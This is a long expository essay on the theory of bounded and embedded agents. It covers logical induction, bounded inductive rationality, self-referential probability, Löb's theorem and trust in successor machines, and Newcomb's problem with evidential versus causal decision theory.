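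Lipman points out that the first condition excludes anyone with a fixed amount of time to think. Such a person might have time to get from I to I′, or from I′ to I″, but not from I to I″. So although the theory doesn't require logical omniscience, it can't describe agents who fall short of it for lack of computing time, which is the usual reason embedded agents do. The theory also takes the person's choices as given, so someone who asks what odds to accept on the digit learns only what their own choices would imply about their beliefs.

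### A market in sentences

Logical induction constrains what the odds should be, but only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true, and the agent must buy or sell shares at its current price. If a share of φ costs 10 cents on day n, the agent's probability for φ that day is 10 per cent, written ℙₙ(φ) = 0.1.

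A slow theorem prover runs in the background. By day n it has produced a finite set of sentences Dₙ, for instance every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The agent tries to assign good prices to sentences before the prover reaches them.

Imaginary traders buy and sell at the agent's prices. A trader is a rule that produces a trading strategy each day, and the strategy turns the history of prices into orders to buy and sell. Each trader must be efficiently computable, which means that the time needed to produce the strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. The size of its orders must also change continuously with the prices. Without this second restriction, the agent could be unable to avoid losing money. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise would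 profit at any price. A continuous trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither.

A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. To state this exactly, let a world W assign "true" or "false" to every sentence, and let PC(Dₙ) be the worlds that agree with Dₙ as far as truth tables can tell. If Tᵢ is the trader's strategy on day i, its possible net worths are

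$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\mathbb P)\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\in PC(D_n)\Big\}.$$

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the prover proves the theorem, and after that gains 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but can never prove either one. A trader who bought ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents a share, has spent $5 on shares that are together worth at least $10.

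The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market. This weakens the ban on Dutch books by protecting the agent only against strategies a limited reasoner could find. The bookmaker who has computed one digit of π can still win 90 cents from the agent, but no efficient method can keep winning forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this criterion. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders and includes more of them each day. It gives each trader a budget to limit its losses and combines their orders into those of one large trader. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, and these prices prevent that.

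### What the market learns

"Logical Induction" lists seventeen properties that people have wanted from reasoning about logic. It bases its criterion on two of them, that a computer can carry out the method and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and then proves that ten more follow. Most of the proofs show how a trader would get rich if the property failed.

For instance, each price converges. If the price of φ kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices also obey all the laws of probability, so the price of a theorem approaches $1 and the price of a contradiction approaches $0.

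A program that waits for proofs could achieve that much for theorems and contradictions. More strikingly, a logical inductor, which is any market that meets the criterion, can learn to price sentences accurately before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. For each input n, the sentence "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2" is true and easy to write down, but checking it means running the program. The inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the program needs a million years for that input. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures before he could prove them.

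The theorem about statistical patterns deals with the digits of π at positions 3, 7, 61 and so on, which grow so fast that even the fourth position is too large to write out in full. Suppose the nth sentence is "the nth of these digits is a 7", and no efficient method, even one with access to the market's prices, selects a subset of the digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If it kept falling to 7 cents, a trader could buy a share each time. About one share in ten would pay out, for an average profit of 3 cents a share, and the trader could limit its risk by never holding more than one unsettled share.

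An inductor also never becomes certain of a sentence that the prover can neither prove nor refute. If some sentences stand for observations instead of mathematics, it can learn from experience. In the limit, its predictions are then at least as good, up to a constant factor, as those of the mixture of programs that AIXI uses to predict its environment. An inductor can also hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, a subject that leads to Löb's theorem and to whether an agent can trust its future self.

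### What it costs

None of these results determines what the price of φ should be today. An inductor still satisfies the criterion if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. An agent could therefore give the 87,653rd digit a 99 per cent chance of being a 7 every day for a century and still be a logical inductor. For a single digit on a single day, the criterion is as permissive as Hacking's rule, and it improves on that rule only over an endless series of questions.

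There is also no general way to calculate how long an inductor will take to price a theorem near $1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the sentence's price against each level. The search would eventually find a proof of any provable sentence. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually be below some level after that level's calculated day. But no program can decide provability in general, so no program can calculate these days.

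Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal", and they present it as a theoretical ideal, not a practical tool. It also has no way of concentrating on the sentences that matter for a decision, so it leaves out the question of which thoughts are worth having. Other gaps concern properties on the list that the authors could not secure:

- **Generalising from examples.** Gaifman asked in 1964 that an agent become certain of a claim about all numbers as it sees every instance confirmed. No computable method can do this and also satisfy the laws of probability in the limit.
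- **Reasoning about false suppositions.** In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once the theorem is proved, its falsity has probability 0 in the limit, and the authors have no guarantee that the inductor's answers about it will be reasonable. An agent that knows its own program needs such answers when it asks what would happen if it took the other bill.
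- **New theories.** An inductor gets better at finding patterns in old data, but only by working through every efficient method in turn. This does little to explain how Einstein arrived at a theory.

In a shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also acknowledge that the algorithm's belief updates are not very transparent. The price of a sentence changes when the balance of a huge number of trades changes, so it may be hard to say which piece of reasoning was responsible.

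Wolfgang Schwarz's 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience* raises a further doubt about impossible worlds. He imagines making a chess move that allows checkmate in two. He knew the bishop move available to his opponent and each of the replies, so it is hard to name an impossible situation that he believed in. In his view, he had all the information but failed to put it together, so a good theory has to model how agents store and retrieve what they know. He finds it more promising to divide the mind into fragments that do not share information, an idea that goes back to David Lewis in 1982. But the fragmentation models he knows of do not explain why someone may combine three facts easily and fail with eight.

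Schwarz does not discuss logical induction, but the theory fits poorly with his argument. It separates what an agent already believes from what it could work out by making the agent write an explicit price beside each sentence. This captures the chess player's failure to draw a conclusion in time, but not trouble in finding or converting stored information, because the prices are always available. Schwarz also warns against assuming that agents store information as sentences, which is how logical inductors store all of theirs. This matters less for designing a machine than for describing a person, since a designer can choose the format, but a machine with a large memory still needs time to search it.

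### From beliefs to choices

Garrabrant found in 2017 that an agent can choose badly if it looks up the market's price for each option and takes the option with the highest price. Suppose the agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and the market wrongly prices taking the ten at zero. The agent takes the five, so bets about what the ten would have brought are never settled, and no trader can make money by correcting the mistake.

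Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. At each step t, it picks an option, estimates its reward as a number αₜ between 0 and 1, and then receives a reward rₜ. It can consult a set of hypotheses, such as all those a computer can evaluate within a certain time. Each hypothesis h recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ.

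A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha_t-r_t)\le 0.$$

Second, it needs a reason to ignore attractive promises. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. Let M be the set of steps at which it does so. The hypothesis's record up to step T is

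$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

and this must fall without limit over the steps at which the agent turns the hypothesis down.

Bets on the digits of π illustrate this. At each step the agent can take a sure payment x, which varies from step to step, or a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit, 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. This promise is always met, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimate of what it will earn must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits can't be predicted efficiently, following this hypothesis earns about 0.5 per test, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 as well. Hypotheses promising 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push the estimate up to a half. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the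 larger of x and a half on average, which requires almost always taking the bet when x is below a half and the payment when x is above.

The general theorem covers any option with pseudo-random payoffs. These payoffs may be completely determined, but no method within the agent's computing limits can select steps on which their average differs from the expected one. If such an option is available at every step, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least the option's average expected value. The rule that a lottery is worth its expected payoff therefore extends to lotteries that seem random only because the agent cannot compute their outcomes.

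An auction among hypotheses produces agents of this kind. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, up to what it can afford. The highest bidder pays its bid, determines the agent's choice and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time and still adds up to infinity, so even one that has failed eventually gets another chance.

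The agent has to be slightly more powerful than its hypotheses. The paper proves that the agent generally cannot run within the same time limit as the hypotheses it covers, but that any extra factor that grows without bound, however slowly, is enough. AIXI*tl*, by comparison, needs exponentially more time than the agents it has to match.

The theory can also handle a world that contains the agent's own program. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option cannot exist here, because it would know which option it was going to take, and whichever that was, the other would pay more. Logical omniscience can therefore be contradictory as well as unrealistic for agents that can be predicted. The boundedly rational agent learns to choose the first option almost every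 time, because the second pays nothing whenever it tries it. The theory also includes a theorem about games between two such agents.

Like logical induction, the theory guarantees nothing about any particular decision. It also considers only the immediate reward, so it does not cover planning. The endless testing is a more serious problem for an embedded agent. If the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends something that would destroy the agent, it may have no later step in which to use what it learned. The theorems assume that the series of decisions continues whatever the agent does.

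### What the later work owes to the earlier

The cornerstone of Garrabrant and colleagues' framework, as they describe it, is the idea of weakening the Dutch book argument, which they trace to Hacking and the philosopher Ellery Eells. They consider Hacking's methods unsatisfactory but similar in spirit to theirs. They credit Savage with the demand that a reasoner's probabilities for remote digits of π match the digits' natural frequencies. They use a theorem from Gaifman's 1964 work to prove that the limiting prices form a probability distribution.

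They drew little from the other attempts. They cite Garber for the history of the problem of old evidence but do not use his method. Lipman's paper on deciding how to decide appears in a list of related work that they say they cannot do justice to, and they do not cite his 1999 paper or Gaifman's 2004 paper. Philosophers supplied much of the problem and the standard for solving it, but the solution came largely from the theory of machine learning. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which AIXI also rests, gave them the idea of pooling every computable expert, and a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues had already used a betting market as a learning algorithm.

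Oesterheld and colleagues build on logical induction and on research into learning from expert advice. They cite Savage's 1967 paper for its bets on π, but not Hacking, Garber, Gaifman or Lipman, although Lipman set out to build a theory of choice without logical omniscience 24 years earlier.

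## Can an agent reason soundly about its own beliefs and successors?

A fact that depends on an agent's beliefs can cause the same trouble as a payoff that depends on its choices. Suppose a technician can read a robot's probabilities from its memory. At noon the technician will switch on a lamp if the robot's probability that the lamp will be on is below one half, and leave it off otherwise. The robot knows all this. If its probability is 0.3, the lamp will be on, and a robot that knows its own probability can work this out and should be certain of it. If its probability is 0.7, the lamp will be off, and the robot should be certain of that instead. The same reasoning rules out every other probability the robot could assign.

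The problem can arise without a technician. Let G be the sentence "the robot's probability for G is below one half". A robot that knows enough arithmetic to refer to its own sentences by number can formulate G, and no probability for G is stable either. The lamp problem cannot arise for AIXI, because its environment cannot read its private work tape, but an embedded agent's memory has no such protection.

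### Beliefs that change the facts

The robot cannot obey the laws of probability, know its own probabilities and know how the lamp works, all at once. In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie used a standard defence of those laws to argue that a rational agent in such a case should break them.

The defence relies on a measure of how far an agent's probabilities are from the truth. A common one, the Brier score, counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, squares the gap between each probability and the truth, and adds up the squares, so lower scores are better. Whatever the weather, a forecaster who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain scores 0.52, while one who gives 0.5 to each scores 0.50. In general, for any probabilities that break the laws of probability, some that obey them score better however the facts turn out.

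This comparison holds the weather fixed while the forecast changes, which is impossible with the lamp. If the robot gives probability x to "on" and y to "off", its score is

$$\begin{cases}(1-x)^2+y^2 & \text{if } x<\tfrac12 \text{ (the lamp is on)},\\ x^2+(1-y)^2 & \text{if } x\ge\tfrac12 \text{ (the lamp is off)}.\end{cases}$$

The best possible score is 0.25, with x = 1/2 and y = 1. The laws of probability require x and y to add up to 1, and a robot that obeys them can do no better than 0.5. So the most accurate robot is certain that the lamp will be off but also assigns a probability of 1/2 to its being on.

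Hilary Greaves published five cases of this kind in the same year. In one, Alice's insecure boss is less likely to promote her the more confident she is. If she gives promotion a probability of x, her chance is 1 − x, so only x = 0.5 matches the chance it produces. In another, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence. Every level of confidence matches the chance it produces, but the expected Brier score is best at the extremes, where certainty of falling scores as well as certainty of success.

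Greaves's hardest case concerns Emily, who can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. Each will come out with probability 1 − q/2, where q is Emily's probability that the child in front of her is there. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out, and the lowest inaccuracy score she can expect is 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out and she can be certain of that too, so she is wrong about only one thing and scores 1. Believing an obvious falsehood therefore improves her accuracy but hardly seems rational. Greaves found that one theory, which judges beliefs by their causal effects on accuracy, handles most of her cases well, but no theory she considered gives the intuitive answer here.

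James Joyce and Brian Weatherson note that Emily's case is the only one of the five that causes problems for every theory Greaves discusses. They reply that the calculation leaves out most of what Emily believes. If she denies that the first child is there, she must also deny "the first child and the second are both outside", and many other truths. She is then completely wrong about half of all the claims that can be built from the eleven basic ones, so her average error is 0.5. If she believes her eyes, it is just under 0.25. This is a good answer to Emily's case, but it doesn't help with the robot's, where only one fact is in question.

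Others deny that the robot needs a definite probability, or that it needs to know the one it has. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment when its own probability is evidence about the claim. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* argues that even gross ignorance of one's beliefs does not have to expose an agent to a sure loss, and that uncertainty about them can be an advantage, for example in managing implicit bias. A robot that could not read its own memory could consistently give the lamp a probability of 0.3, but an agent that wants to improve itself has good reason to read its memory.

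### Can a system vouch for its own proofs?

All-or-nothing knowledge leads to a similar contradiction. Logicians usually treat "the agent knows that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence in the way "not" does. They can instead treat "known" as a predicate, a property that sentences have, like being seven words long. An agent that wants to evaluate its own reasoning has a use for the predicate, because it can then express general claims such as "every sentence I know is true". In 1963 Richard Montague proved that two ordinary principles become inconsistent when knowledge or necessity is a predicate of sentences:

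- If the agent knows a sentence, the sentence is true.
- If these principles and arithmetic together prove a sentence, the agent knows it.

Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know D. This argument proves D, so by the second principle the agent does know D, which is a contradiction.

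For a machine that reasons by proof, "known" becomes "provable in T", where T is the machine's system of axioms and rules. The second principle then holds, because whenever T proves a sentence it can also prove that it has done so. The machine therefore has to give up the first. Löb's theorem, which led the agent with the two bills to take the five, determines exactly how much it loses. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and T ⊢ φ when T really does prove it. For any consistent or inconsistent T that includes basic arithmetic,

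$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box\varphi\to\varphi,\quad\text{then } T\vdash\varphi.$$

In words, T can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. The proof uses another self-referential sentence:

1. Let L be equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".
2. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and from these two facts it can derive φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, φ is provable".
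3. By assumption, T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Together with step 2 this gives "if L is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to L. So T has proved L.
4. T can therefore prove that L is provable, and by step 3 it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the result is Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### Building a successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for machines that build other machines. Suppose a robot takes an action only when T proves that the action is safe. It has designed a faster replacement that follows the same rule with the same T, which seems to make it the easiest successor to trust. The robot then tries to prove that switching on the replacement is safe.

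The robot can read the replacement's code and prove that the replacement will do b only if T proves that b is safe. It must then prove that if T proves b is safe, b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this conditional only if T already proves that b is safe. So the robot would need a proof of safety for everything the replacement might do. If b is dangerous and T proves only truths, no such proof exists. In that case the replacement would never do b, but the robot cannot prove this because it cannot prove that T proves only truths.

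The robot could avoid the problem by predicting exactly what its replacement will do, but then the replacement would be of little use. A theory of trust therefore has to allow for a successor whose actions the builder cannot predict. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The robot faces the same obstacle in trusting its future self.

One workaround is to give the replacement a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "whatever T₀ proves is true", let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on up the sequence. A robot that uses T₁ can trust a replacement that uses T₀. Each replacement can trust only a still weaker system, so a robot that starts at T₅ can have five trusted generations, each mathematically weaker than the last, although a self-improving machine is supposed to become more capable.

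An endless sequence of systems, each proving the next one sound, removes the countdown but can cause another failure, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose a robot has to press a button eventually, but any day will do. On Monday it knows that Tuesday's robot will act only on a proof that the button will eventually get pressed. It trusts such proofs, so it concludes that waiting is safe. Every later robot reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. The assumption that whatever a later robot proves is true is therefore false as well as unprovable.

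Researchers have also tried changing the test that a successor has to pass. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor considers a program that accepts any successor it can prove safe. The program cannot prove itself safe, so Payor adjusts the test to restore its self-trust. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, suggested instead assuming a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm, within which the rest of the system could still become very powerful. This may make the obstacle matter less, but the machine can never improve the fixed part.

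### Almost knowing one's own probabilities

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also worked on a probabilistic approach with Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that no consistent language with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. The four authors asked in 2013 whether a language could at least describe a probability for each of its own sentences. Let P be an agent's actual probabilities, and let ℙ be the symbol the agent uses for them in its own reasoning. Full self-knowledge would make the agent certain of the exact value of each P(φ), and G rules that out. They required instead that for all fractions a and b,

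$$a<P(\varphi)<b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\big(a<\mathbb P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1,$$

where the corner marks turn φ into a name for itself. The agent knows its probability to any desired precision, but not necessarily the exact value.

This small gap lets the robot assign G a consistent probability. If it gave G a probability above one half, it would be certain that it had done so, and therefore certain that G is false. If it gave G less than one half, it would be certain that G is true. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half. The robot is then certain that its probability for G lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and also between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it thinks there is an even chance that the probability is very slightly below one half. It can treat the lamp the same way. The lamp will be off, so the robot's belief is less accurate than Caie's incoherent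 one, but it obeys the laws of probability.

Probabilities with this property provably exist, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. However, they involve an odd pattern of belief about infinite collections. For every positive whole number n, the robot is certain that its probability for G is not 1/n or more below one half. Yet it gives an even chance to the claim that, for some n, its probability is at least that far below. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that suitable probabilities exist without giving a way to compute them. Logical induction later supplied a computable version, in which the probability of a sentence like G approaches the threshold over time.

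The agent still cannot be certain that it obeys the principle. Let H be the sentence "the agent's probability for H is below 1". If the agent gave H a probability below 1, it would be certain that it did, and so certain of H, which is a contradiction. It must therefore give H a probability of 1. But an agent certain that it obeys the principle and the laws of probability could follow this argument. It would conclude that its probability for H is 1 and so be certain that H is false, which contradicts giving H a probability of 1.

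Philosophers have adapted Saul Kripke's theory of truth to the same problem. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* builds on an account that treats necessity as a predicate despite Montague's result. It gives some sentences only a range of probabilities, which may be as wide as 0 to 1. A range of 0 to 1 accurately describes the robot's position, but it is little help when the robot has to bet on the lamp. The paper also rewrites the principle of self-knowledge with a separate predicate for truth, which makes the principle consistent.

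### Trusting a later self

An agent can trust its later self without assuming that the later self is always right. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person's present and future probabilities should satisfy

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A\mid P_{\text{later}}(A)=x\big)=x.$$

Christiano and colleagues' principle is about what an agent knows of its present beliefs, whereas van Fraassen's is about how far it should defer to its future ones. The courier satisfies van Fraassen's principle automatically if she expects to update by Bayes's rule. There is a 31 per cent chance that a traffic warning will raise her probability for a jam from 0.3 to about 0.77, and a 69 per cent chance that silence will lower it to about 0.09. The average of these two values, weighted by their chances, is her current 0.3.

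Van Fraassen defended his principle with a Dutch book spread over time. Suppose the courier's probability for a jam is 0.3 today, but she is sure it will be 0.5 tomorrow. A bookmaker can buy a bet from her today for 30 cents that pays $1 if there is a jam, then sell it back to her tomorrow for 50 cents. She loses 20 cents whether or not there is a jam.

Ordinary forgetting makes the principle look too strong. Someone who knows what she had for breakfast today can expect to be unsure of it in a year, but that gives her no reason to be unsure now. David Christensen pointed out in 1991 that a bookmaker can also profit from two people who disagree, by buying bets from one and selling them to the other, even if neither is irrational. Briggs concludes that some Dutch books reveal self-doubt rather than incoherence, and that an agent should come close to obeying the principle when she is nearly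 certain that she will update correctly. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) goes further, arguing that people who violate the principle face no sure loss and only appear to because philosophers have considered too narrow a range of gambling scenarios.

Briggs's qualification seems right, and it matters for machines. An agent should defer to a successor that has the agent's information and handles it well, but van Fraassen's formula doesn't show whether a particular successor does. Judging this is awkward when the successor is the agent's own future self because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out, someone who doubts her own judgment has to use that judgment to do so.

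In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to the question of successors, using probabilities instead of proofs. They build on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say that a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent does not want to change it in its later selves. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

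If such an agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once, trust is easy to prove. As long as the world rewards only outward behaviour, anything the agent could achieve by rewiring itself, it could also achieve by choosing that behaviour directly. But this agent never has to trust a later decision, because it made every decision at the start. An agent that chooses one response at a time is more realistic, but it can get stuck. Suppose it earns $10 if it presses a green button on two occasions, $5 if it presses a red one both times, and nothing if it mixes them. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, even though it could earn more by rewiring itself to press green both times.

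Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such coordination failures do not happen, and that each act of rewiring fixes only one later response. For the agent, forcing itself to do b tomorrow is then worth as much as leaving itself alone and learning that it will do b anyway. Neither is worth more than learning that it will do whatever is best. The agent knows that it will choose by its usual rule, and it expects that choice to be worth as much as the best action, so it has nothing to gain from the rewiring. It reaches this conclusion without knowing what it will do tomorrow, as the Vingean principle requires.

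The weak point is the assumption that the agent correctly estimates the value of its future choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption by letting the estimate be too low by up to ε. Self-modification can then look better than leaving things alone, but by at most ε. Full trust requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all the available modifications together. No agent can learn this way about a permanent change to itself, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

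In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, one commenter gives up on the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and have "much less suspicious-looking solutions". Those results still don't realistically describe an agent that has not finished its calculations. Demski and colleagues would like to use logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, Demski has since given updateless theories a lower priority and now studies agents that do update. He uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI, and asks when one should trust the other.

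## What does Newcomb's problem show about agents that can be predicted?

If an agent can forecast what its later self will choose, somebody else may be able to forecast it too and act on the forecast. The physicist William Newcomb invented a puzzle about this in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The night before, a predictor who is nearly always right scanned the agent's brain. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

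People who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million. But the million is already in that box or it isn't, and either way both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque one alone.

### Good news and good results

The courier could use the same probability of a jam for both roads because her choice did not affect the traffic. Often, though, the probabilities have to vary with the act. For example, studying raises a student's chance of passing, and he overlooks this if he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail.

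Two versions of expected utility theory handle this differently. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, uses the probability of each state s given the news that the agent does a:

$$V(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(a,s).$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that s would be the case if the agent were to do a, written a □→ s:

$$U(a)=\sum_s P(a\,\Box\!\!\to s)\,u(a,s).$$

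Robert Stalnaker proposed the causal formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with an example. If we learned that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944, we would conclude that something stopped Hitler from using them. But if Germany had had them, he would probably have used them.

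Some "if" statements, such as "if I tossed this coin, it would land heads", may be neither true nor false. Lewis's 1981 version of CDT therefore avoids using them. It averages over hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts, giving each act the value Σ P(K)u(a,K). Later authors have also used causal graphs to work out these dependencies. These versions all recommend the same act in Newcomb's problem.

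Suppose the agent thinks the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, whichever choice she is predicting. On EDT,

$$V(\text{one box})=0.95\times 1{,}000{,}000=950{,}000,$$

$$V(\text{both})=0.05\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.95\times 1{,}000=51{,}000.$$

Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Her choice comes too late to change whether it is there, so on CDT taking only that box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

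EDT does not need such a good predictor. If she is right with probability p, one box has the higher value when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p>1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p)+1{,}000\,p,$$

which holds whenever p is above 0.5005. A predictor who is right 50.05 per cent of the time is barely better than a coin, and anything above that is enough. Nor does either theory treat perfect accuracy as a special case. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, argues that the common feeling that an infallible predictor changes the problem is a cognitive illusion, according to PhilPapers' *causal decision theory* bibliography.

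### Why ain'cha rich?

The simplest argument for taking both boxes is dominance, the principle that one act is better than another if it does better in every state that the agent cannot affect. Nozick also imagined a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent knows what a better-informed adviser would say without asking her.

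Oddly, EDT can also recommend paying a large sum to avoid free information. Suppose the predictor threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box unless he pays her $100,000. Once he has seen the contents, EDT recommends taking both boxes. If he refuses to pay, the predictor will therefore probably have foreseen that he would take both, and he can expect $51,000. If he pays and takes one box, he can expect $850,000, so EDT recommends paying.

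One-boxers reply, "If you're so clever, why ain'cha rich?" Schwarz's textbook answers that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class did not make them rich. The predictor gave one-boxers a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and two-boxers a choice between nothing and $1,000, so on this view it rewarded people for being irrational.

This answers the argument once the prediction has been made. Before then, the two sides largely agree. Even on CDT, an agent who can bind herself to take one box should do so, because binding herself would cause the predictor to put the million in. The same goes for an engineer choosing a robot's program before the predictor inspects it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* accepts that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but holds that the act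 itself is irrational. Supporters of resolute choice, and of updateless and functional decision theory, reject evaluating the act separately from the plan.

Some one-boxers seem to be thinking about such commitments rather than about evidence. Schwarz found that many of his one-boxing students would still take only one box if both were transparent and they could see the million. EDT recommends taking both in that case, because the agent already knows what the boxes contain.

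Nozick wrote that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly, with each side thinking that "the opposing half is just being silly" (quoted in *Newcomb's Problem*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reported a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers at leading departments, in which 31.4 per cent accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent towards taking one. The other 47.4 per cent gave another answer, were undecided, did not know the problem well enough or skipped the question.

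In the larger 2020 survey, 39.0 per cent favoured both boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured one. These shares exclude the 714 of 1,785 respondents who, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it. In comparable departments, with answers counted the same way, 31.2 per cent chose both boxes and 20.1 per cent chose one, almost the same as in 2009. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered in 2020, 73 per cent would take both boxes and only 21 per cent would take one. Specialists may have better reasons for their view, but people who already find CDT convincing may also be more likely to enter the field, and the survey data cannot distinguish these explanations.

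### Bad genes and bad news

Defenders of CDT have looked for cases where following the evidence seems foolish. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In Schwarz's textbook, smoking adds 1 to an agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. The chance of cancer is 0.8 if the agent smokes and 0.2 if she does not. On EDT, smoking is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not smoking is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so she should give up. But giving up would not change her genes. She would lose the pleasure of smoking and avoid only the evidence that she is likely to get cancer.

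Ellery Eells replied in the early 1980s with the "tickle defence". The gene leads people to smoke by making them want to, and the agent can notice this desire, or "tickle", before she decides. If her chance of cancer given the desire is 0.8, it stays at 0.8 whether or not she smokes, because her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. Smoking is now worth −7 and not smoking −8, so she should smoke according to EDT as well as CDT.

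Eells applied the same argument to Newcomb's problem. The agent's beliefs and desires are a common cause of her choice and the prediction. If she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about what the predictor did, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

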